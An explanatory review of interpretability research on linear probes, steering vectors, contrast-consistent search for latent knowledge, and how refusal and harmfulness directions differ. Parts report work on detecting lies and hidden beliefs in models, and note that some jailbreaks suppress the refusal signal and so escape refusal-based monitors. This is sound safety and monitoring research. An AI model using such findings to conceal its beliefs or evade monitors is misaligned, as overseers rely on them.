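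As a probe, (9, 1) is better. With Gaussian variation, its AUROC is about 0.93, compared with 0.81 for the mean difference, (2, 2), which gives the unreliable second number as much weight as the first. For steering, however, adding (2, 2) turns an average negative activation into an average positive one, while a multiple of (9, 1) that raises the first number by 2 raises the second by only 0.22.

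The best probe may use a number that the concept doesn't affect. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first is the concept's value plus random noise and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise, so a probe along (1, −1) recovers the concept's value exactly. But the mean difference lies along (1, 0), and steering with (1, −1) would needlessly lower the second number.

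The covariance links the two kinds of direction. Multiplying the entries of (9, 1) by the variances 1 and 9 gives (9, 9), which points the same way as the mean difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) derives the general version of this result from earlier work on brain imaging, then tests whether the distinction matters in real language models.

### Testing the directions in between

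Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole series of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference. The formula is

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

with each vector rescaled to length 1. The term λI adds the same amount, λ, to the variance of every number. In the example with variances 1 and 9, setting λ to 5 changes them to 6 and 14 and gives the direction (7, 3). As λ grows, the original variances matter less and the direction approaches the mean difference. Some positive λ is also a practical necessity. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and with fewer examples than dimensions Σ has no inverse.

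Sadeghi and Becker expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tested 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ plus the mean difference. They computed directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The truthfulness directions came from true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The sentiment directions came from 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. The texts were labelled by class but not matched one-to-one, and a mean difference does not require matching.

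Each direction was evaluated by its AUROC on held-out text and by its effect when added to the activations. For truthfulness, the effect was the change in the true answer's log-likelihood relative to that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive words over negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

A direction could score better in such a comparison simply by disturbing the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that caused the same size of side effect, which they measured on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. After each sentence, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's predictions for the next token with and without steering. They took the average divergence that the mean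 difference caused at a moderate strength, then recorded every other direction's steering effect at the strength that caused the same average divergence.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe and the best steering vector were different directions. Probing worked best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the mean difference. Probing and steering differed most in Gemma, where the mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.60, barely better than guessing, but still steered the model.

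For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. Much of this gap arises because the directions at the probe end of the series had a cosine similarity of only 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, and the budget allowed them to be just 1.3–1.5 times as strong, which was too little to compensate. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of the push along the mean difference matters, and correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations. The assumption is only approximate, because some directions steered more strongly than predicted.

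Sentiment looked like a partial exception when probing and steering used different texts. Probing used long extracts from reviews, while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words and the closing phrase. With these texts, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short texts for both, the direction at λ = τ fell to 22–54% of the mean difference's effect. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing.

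They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each, they identified the range of directions within one standard error of the best, once for probing and once for steering. The steering range lay further toward the mean difference in 59 combinations, and in 55 of these the two ranges did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model toward truthfulness at all. When they rotated activations toward the direction instead of adding it, the separation also held in the four combinations where the side effect was large enough to compare.

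The disadvantage of steering with a probe direction is smaller for some concepts. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker built directions for "unknown" from questions that a model could or could not answer correctly in six attempts. Steering with the mean difference made the models say "I don't know" more often on questions where they had given varying wrong answers. The increase was 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 32, 28 and 18 for the probe direction and 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction with the same side effect. On questions where the models kept repeating the same wrong answer, the mean difference added only 2 to 5 points.

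These experiments cover three concepts and three models of moderate size. Sadeghi and Becker also computed all their directions from formulas, so the results may not hold for every trained classifier.

### Carrying a direction into another model

Probes and steering vectors also need different treatment when researchers transfer them between models. Activations in two models have different dimensions, and their individual numbers don't correspond, so Sadeghi and Becker connected each pair of models with linear maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. One matrix, M, predicts model B's activation from model A's, and a separately fitted matrix, R, predicts A's from B's.

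A steering vector v is a shift in A's activations, so the corresponding shift in B is Mv. A probe w is a rule for scoring A's activations. Applying it to an activation h in B means mapping h back to A with R and then scoring it, which gives w·(Rh). This equals (Rᵀw)·h, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped, so the probe in B is Rᵀw. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma with M instead of Rᵀ, the probes had at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes.

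With the correct rules, probes transferred more reliably than steering vectors. Across 12 cases (two concepts for each of six ordered pairs of models), a transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases. However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

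The comparison may also overstate how well the probes did, because an AUROC near its maximum of 1 changes little even when the classes move closer together. When separation was measured directly, probes kept 65–79% of it and did better in nine of the 12 cases. The linear maps also predicted activations less accurately on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

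## Can contrast pairs show what a model believes without labels?

Computing a mean difference or training a classifier requires labels, and people can't label answers they don't know. This limits what a probe for truth can reveal. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs of opposite answers to the same question and relies on the rule that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct. Burns and colleagues hoped to recover what a model represents as true even when its output is false. However, many features other than truth obey the same rule, and in several experiments the method found one of those instead.

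### How contrast-consistent search works

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", Burns and colleagues append "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and record the activation at the last token of each. The two texts differ in their final word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the word, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, and do the same for the "No" texts.

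Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and the second is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Subtracting the "no" activation from the "yes" activation gives (2, 6) if the right answer is yes and (−2, 6) if it is no. With equally many questions of each kind, the mean difference is (0, 6), which reflects only the word. Subtracting each side's average first leaves differences of (2, 0) and (−2, 0). These vary only with truth, but their mean is zero, so the method has to find truth from the variation. If the right answer to every question were yes, every "yes" text would be true and every "no" text false, so subtracting the averages would remove truth along with the word.

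A probe then converts each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be its output for the "yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "no" text. Training looks for the probe with the lowest average of

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second, the confidence loss, penalises a probe that outputs one half for everything. The predicted answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above one half. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the average is 0.85, so the predicted answer is "yes".

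| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undecided |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Yes |

Swapping the probe's two outputs reverses its answer without changing the loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each set of predictions both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so a probe can't score below 50%.

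Making the pairs also takes human judgement. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) pairs a true statement with a false one, and points out that whoever writes the pair must know which is true, even though the calculation doesn't use this information. Appending "yes" and "no" to a question avoids that requirement, but someone still has to supply questions with exactly one right answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that contrast-consistent search needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

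Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and common-sense reasoning. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a classifier trained with labels reached 83.7%. (They left a sixth model out of the average because its training had included most of the datasets.)

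They also tried to mislead the models by placing questions with wrong answers before the real one. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But questions with correct answers affected the models in much the same way, so the unusual format may have caused the drop rather than the false answers. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model has knowledge its output doesn't show.

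### The pairs matter more than the loss

Simpler methods do almost as well as contrast-consistent search on the same pairs. In the comparison by Burns and colleagues, contrast-consistent search had an accuracy of 71.2%. The first principal component of the normalised differences reached 70.1%, and a search for a direction that splits the differences into two clusters reached 70.2%. Neither of these simpler methods uses the rule that a pair's probabilities sum to one, so most of the performance must come from the pairs and their normalisation.

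The similarity is less surprising once the principal component is written out. If a and b are the normalised scores of the two sides along some direction, then

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab.

This is large when both scores are far from zero and have opposite signs, which is roughly when the confidence and consistency losses are small.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested the two losses separately in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using five datasets on which the full method worked well. With the confidence loss alone, average accuracy was 81–100%, depending on the dataset. With the consistency loss alone, it was 60–70%, so the loss that expresses a logical property of truth contributed less. The confidence loss draws the probe toward directions in which activations vary widely, although it had seemed to be only a safeguard against a useless solution.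 On film reviews, probes trained with this loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

### Other features satisfy the same rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks something else. A probe can track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal, and still reach zero loss, the lowest possible value. It does so by outputting 1 for the "yes" text and 0 for the "no" text when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. The loss is zero because the two outputs always sum to one and the smaller is always zero, even though the probe's answers depend only on whether each question mentions an animal.

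A second theorem starts from any trained probe. Replacing both outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ reverses the answer to a question but leaves a symmetrical version of the loss unchanged. Doing this for selected questions can therefore produce any set of answers at the same loss. Neither theorem shows that a linear probe could compute such outputs from a real model's activations, or that training would find them. Whether training finds them depends on which features are prominent in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues tested this by planting prominent features.

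In the first experiment, they ended each film-review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised methods' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%. The principal component separated the two words instead. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting values, also separated the words, some of them perfectly.

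Both sides of a pair end with the same planted word, "Banana" or "Shed". Subtracting one side's activation from the other removes the word's effect if the word adds a fixed vector to the activation. But if the effect of changing "positive" to "negative" depends on which word follows, the differences form two groups, one for each word, and the method can find the direction that separates them.

A more realistic version inserted an opinion about each review from a character named Alice. The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected whether the word attributed to Alice matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking an opinion.

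The third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer for companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answer, while the principal component mostly still gave the right topic. So the direction found doesn't always track a planted feature, and the result can depend on the method and even on the random start.

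Stricter logical requirements might rule out features like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt they would rule out a character's beliefs. If a model can simulate someone with coherent beliefs, those beliefs satisfy the same rules as the model's own. Burns has suggested that a model would have few such features, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because predicting internet text should reward a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

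Labels don't necessarily solve this problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight lie-detection probes from earlier work, and many failed on these responses, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona.

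### Negation and the meaning of belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested contrast-consistent search on plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the probes had a very low loss but were only 50–57% accurate, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

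Some of the probes had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, a small neural network used as a probe output an average of 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one. These outputs nearly sum to one whichever statement is true. The probe could detect negation despite the normalisation meant to hide it, because subtracting averages only removes a constant shift, and a nonlinear probe can use other differences between the two sets. In a shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann attribute this failure specifically to the nonlinear probes. Linear probes were no more accurate, at 53–56%.

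Probes trained with labels also did poorly on negated statements. After training on other subjects, they classified 81–83% of scientific facts correctly but only 37–41% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to 53–60%.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replied that such failures depend more on the model than on the probe. They trained labelled probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes worked for none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, for four in Llama 3.1 8B and for all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, although Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The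 unlabelled search could still settle on negation, even in a model that represents truth well.

Levinstein and Herrmann also objected that no test of logical coherence can isolate truth. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also sum to one. This example doesn't work against contrast-consistent search, because a probe for "true and commonly believed" would give low scores to both an obscure fact and its negation, which the consistency loss would penalise. "Believed by most people" is a better example, because if most people accept a statement, they normally reject its negation.

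Even a probe that found truth would not measure how strongly a model believes something. Suppose a model represents a statement as 60% likely. Outputs of 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation would be accurate, but their loss is 0.16, while the loss for 0.99 and 0.01 is almost zero. Training therefore pushes the outputs toward 0 and 1.

The probe may also extract information that doesn't affect what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and come entirely from his advice, but he doesn't believe them. They argue that an internal pattern counts as a belief only if it carries information about the truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four criteria of this kind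 and leaves open the possibility that no representation in a model meets them.

Burns and colleagues had not tested their method, contrast-consistent search, on models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable test. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built one by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, which showed up in their written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie, though contrast-consistent search was not among the four detectors tested. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the test favoured beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

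### Checking opposite statements against each other

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended the method to matched pairs of harmful and safe statements and tested it on 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Some pairs contain a statement and its negation, while others contain two separate claims, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so every pair gives four inputs.

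Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and u⁺ and u⁻ those for the harmful statement. Accepting one statement should go with rejecting the other, so s⁺ should be close to u⁻, and s⁻ close to u⁺. Sadiekh and colleagues measure this with

polar consistency = ±½[(s⁺ − u⁻)² + (s⁻ − u⁺)²],

contradiction index = s⁺u⁺ + s⁻u⁻.

The first measure is negative if the probe favours the safe statement under one answer word and the harmful statement under the other. Values near zero are best, despite the measure's name. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

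In one of their examples, the probe outputs 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one, which gives a polar consistency of 0.001 and a contradiction index of 0.17. Outputs that favour the harmful statement just as clearly (0.14 and 0.86 for the safe statement, 0.91 and 0.09 for the harmful one) give similar values, 0.003 and 0.20. So the two measures show whether the probe's outputs are coherent, but they hardly distinguish a preference for safe statements from a preference for harmful ones.

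The probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, and in 1.6% of layers in smaller models. In the dataset built from negations, the probe can't have done this just by detecting negation, because "not" appears in about half of the harmful statements and about half of the safe ones. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. The two kinds of pairs differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 on these measures.

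Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the probes detect knowledge encoded in the model. The control suggests that "not" matters for more than its position, though "ttt" also makes the sentences strange. But harmful statements are usually more hostile than safe ones, so the probe could be tracking tone rather than what the model represents as true. The same doubt applies to their finding that instruction-tuned models had higher accuracy and fewer contradictions, because safety training may have made harmfulness more prominent without changing what the model represents as true.

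### What the search finds when several features compete

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested contrast-consistent search, principal components and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. One task was to tell correct from incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement is more prominent in the model's activations.

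Naming the desired feature in the prompt didn't reliably help methods find it. Canavan and colleagues asked the model about either the factual correctness or the political leaning of a set of political claims. Even when they asked about correctness, almost every method's predictions matched political leaning better than correctness. The exceptions were methods that combined many principal components.

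The methods also gave confident scores to questions without a factual answer. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political value judgements, their scores for the value judgements were spread nearly as widely as those for the solutions. Combining the unsupervised loss with labelled examples from an easier task only partly prevented these problems. Researchers could miss such failures in real use, because the methods are most useful when there are no labels to check them against.

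Schouten and Bloem offer a partial check on whether the pairs isolate a single feature. Instead of training a probe, they calculate the directions along which the two normalised sides of a pair are most strongly opposed, and rank them. If the pairs do isolate a single feature, one direction should stand out in the ranking. The calculation also gives the same result every time, whereas contrast-consistent search can depend heavily on its random start. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of contrast-consistent search ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 runs.

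On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two directions stood out. In one example, the model had to choose whether a host serving dinner was more likely to lead to hungry guests or gracious ones. The top-ranked direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, and its accuracy on the task was close to chance. The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 runs of contrast-consistent search. But Schouten and Bloem needed the labels to find that the second direction predicted the right answers.

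## What else can the direction pick up besides the concept?

Labels show which side of each pair is positive, but the mean difference still includes any other feature that consistently differs between the two sides. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers found directions that track answer letters, output labels, topics, gender, whether an answer is present, or a model's tendency to refuse.

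### Answer letters

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether a steering vector follows the meaning of an answer or the letter assigned to it. Most of their data came from NormBank, a collection of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. The two sides of a pair share the setting and the behaviour and differ only in a detail such as the person's job.

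In every prompt used to compute the vector, A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Gao and colleagues read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model would answer. The correct letter is C for the chef and A for the engineer, so the letter always changes with the judgement.

Gao and colleagues then froze the vector and reassigned the letters. In one reassignment, A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector from taboo to expected should then favour A over B if it represents the judgement, and C over A if it represents the old letters. They measured how much steering changed the log-probability of one answer relative to the other, beyond the change caused by random vectors of the same length. With the original letters, the change averaged 4.63, equivalent to multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 100. With the reassignment above, steering moved the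 model toward the old letters by 3.00 and away from the intended meaning by 0.33. Across all five possible reassignments, the effect ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 for the old letters and from −0.97 to 2.18 for the meaning.

A was always listed first, so the vector could also have tracked an answer's position. To check this, Gao and colleagues varied the order of the options. They also replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, counting Z and 3 as the counterparts of C. The table gives the average effects over all these conditions.

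| Model | Meaning | Old letter or its counterpart | Old position in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The letter mattered more than the position in all four models, and more than the meaning in all but Qwen. The same split appeared on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect on the meaning was larger than the effect on the letter under all five reassignments. But that test used layers about halfway through three of the four models. On NormBank, the effect on the meaning was also slightly larger at half depth, and the effect on the letter became larger only in later layers. The layer may therefore explain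 the different result as much as the dataset does.

To reduce the letters' influence, Gao and colleagues computed a direction under each of the six letter assignments and averaged them. The letters had led the meaning by 0.58 on average, but with the averaged direction the meaning led by 0.96, although in Mistral the letters still led slightly. The effect under the original assignment dropped from 4.62 to 1.26, which suggests that the letters had caused much of it. When the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" instead, the averaged direction had a larger effect than the original, 3.91 compared with 2.85.

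Not every vector from multiple-choice questions has this problem. Gao and colleagues also tested Panickssery and colleagues' hallucination and refusal vectors. These kept 94–110% of their effect when A and B were swapped.

### When success coincides with one label

When researchers find a direction by contrasting a model's successes with its failures, the direction can also pick up the correct label. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models deciding whether a statement follows from a premise or contradicts it. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model correctly inferred from "Alice is a friend of Bob" that Bob is a friend of Alice. But it also inferred from "Alice is married to Bob" that Alice is married to Alice. It recognised none of the 4,957 contradictions in the data, so all of them would be among the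 failures.

Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the average activation on failures from the average on successes, hoping to use the difference to repair faulty reasoning. Nearly all the successes were items whose correct label was "entailment", and nearly all the failures were items whose correct label was "contradiction", so the resulting direction also reflected the difference between the two labels.

When they applied the vector only to the kinds of questions the model had failed, accuracy rose to 100%. When they applied it to 500 questions of the kinds the model already answered correctly, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. If the vector had improved the model's reasoning, the model should still have answered these questions correctly.

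Two further tests suggest that the vector picks up the label. Adding a constant to the model's output score for the desired label, without changing its activations, gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks. The vector also had its full effect when Yuan and Vlachos added it only at the token where the model writes the label, but no effect when they added it only during the written reasoning before that token.

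Yuan and Vlachos measured 100% accuracy on the original data at steering strengths from 0.25 to 1, even when they applied the vector to every question. Accuracy collapsed only between 1 and 1.5. They used 1.5 in their main test, which a weaker version of the vector might have passed. It is therefore unclear whether, as they write, no strength restores the contradictions without harming the other answers.

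They suggest balancing the labels among successes and failures, removing the component of the vector that affects the label's output score, and swapping the labels in the templates, but they report no results for these three remedies.

### Topic

In Xenos and colleagues' experiment with a deliberate topic imbalance, the mean-based direction pointed largely toward the topic. To measure how much this damaged steering, they compared directions from the imbalanced set with directions from an equally large set with natural topic proportions, using ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the score is their harmonic mean.

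The direction was the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all concepts. Its score was 0.565 with natural proportions and 0.306 with the imbalance. Because Xenos and colleagues had planted the imbalance, they knew the topic direction u, a vector of length 1, and could remove it from a steering vector v:

v − (u·v)u.

This restored the score to 0.583. In the three-number example from the beginning, the second number tracks the concept and the third tracks length. Removing (0, 0, 1) from the contaminated difference (0, 2, 1) similarly leaves (0, 2, 0).

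Researchers usually don't know the nuisance direction, so Xenos and colleagues proposed a method that uses the other concepts in the dataset instead. They measure all activations from the average over all concepts, and give each direction u the value

(average squared projection of the target's activations onto u) − r × (the same average for the other concepts).

The number r sets how strongly the method penalises variation in the other concepts. The method keeps the part of the steering vector that lies along the few perpendicular directions with the highest values and discards the rest. Suppose the average squared projection along the concept direction is 4 for the target and 1 for the others, while along the topic direction it is 3 for the target and 5 for the others. With r = 1, the concept direction has a value of 4 − 1 = 3 and the topic direction has a value of 3 − 5 = −2, so the method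 keeps the concept direction and drops the topic direction.

With the imbalanced data, this method scored 0.543 without any topic labels, and its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction. But the method depends on the other concepts varying in topic. If their average along the topic were 1 instead of 5, the topic direction would have a value of 2 and the method could keep it. In a separate experiment, 5 to 10 additional concepts gave most of the benefit. The planted topics may also have been an easy case, because Xenos and colleagues defined them by clustering activations, which favours topics that a linear method can remove.

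### Gender and other social attributes

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* describes an age direction that also changes gender. The direction comes from pairs such as a young woman and an old man, which a language model wrote for steering an image generator. The paper tries to prevent this by asking the language model for balanced pairs, such as "young person" and "old person", and by averaging only the vectors for the words "young" and "old". It shows example images as evidence but doesn't measure how much gender information remains in the direction. Some could remain because a text encoder's vector for "old" may include information from the words around it.

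*EquiSteer* (2026) handles social attributes during generation, using a fixed list of attributes and a steering vector for each. If a prompt doesn't specify one of these attributes, the method removes the activation's components along all the listed vectors, then adds the vector for the chosen attribute at a typical strength. It leaves unlisted attributes unchanged.

Balancing the pairs can't remove an association that the model itself has learned. Braun calls two features entangled if their directions aren't perpendicular, because moving along one then also changes the other. In word embeddings, for example, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "nurse". Projecting out the gender direction makes a profession's direction perpendicular to it. If gender is (1, 0) and the profession is (0.6, 0.8), the projection leaves (0, 0.8). But the result is no longer exactly the direction that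 the model uses for the profession.

### An answer or a correct answer

The choice of negative texts can add something besides the concept to the direction, even if the positive texts are perfect. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed two directions from the same 50 questions. For the first, they subtracted the activation for each question with an empty answer from the activation for the same question with its correct answer. For the second, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers instead. They then used each direction to choose among the options in new science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark.

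| Model | Accuracy of the model's most probable answer | Accuracy with empty answers as negatives | Accuracy with wrong answers as negatives | Consistency, empty | Consistency, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% | 49.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% | 27.2 | 10.1 |

With empty answers as negatives, two of the models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Yet the direction was far more consistent from question to question than with wrong answers as negatives, where consistency is the length of the mean difference divided by the average standard deviation of the differences in each dimension. Armstrong and colleagues' explanation is that adding any answer to a question changes the activation in a similar way, so the direction mostly represents whether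 an answer is present. Subtracting wrong answers cancels this shared change.

A two-number example shows why the presence of an answer can distort the direction so much. The first number represents whether there is an answer and the second whether it is correct, so an empty answer is (0, 0), a correct one is (5, 1) and a wrong one is (5, −1). Subtracting the empty answer from the correct one gives the direction (5, 1). Taking dot products with this direction gives the correct answer a score of 26 and the wrong one 24. If the first number varies by 1 between answers, the scores change by 5, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Subtracting the wrong answer from the correct one gives (0, 2), so the first number has no effect on the score.

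The one exception was the twelfth of Llama's 16 layers, where the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 and the one with empty answers as negatives was slightly more accurate, at 58.0% against 53.2%.

Subtracting activations for wrong answers from those for right answers doesn't produce a general direction for correctness. Directions computed from science questions, school biology questions and the misconception questions in TruthfulQA had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.15 in Llama and Qwen. The science direction worked on related school subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

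### Harmfulness or refusal

A chat model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a direction computed from the two sets could represent the harmfulness of the request, the refusal, or a mixture. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished these by adding harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

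At the last token of the request itself, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. The activations thus reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal a few tokens later. Directions computed at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

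Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction had made the request seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

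This is good evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent harmfulness, but it leaves open what "refusal" means. Commenting on an online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may mainly elicit words associated with refusing, and that it's not yet known whether models represent the decision to decline.

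The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters for monitoring because some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains high. A probe for refusal would miss them. A detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

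Later work has found the same separation in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer between the harmfulness direction in a multilingual model and the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. Harmful and harmless requests were most clearly separated at layer 9, whereas the change that accompanies refusal kept growing toward the last layers.

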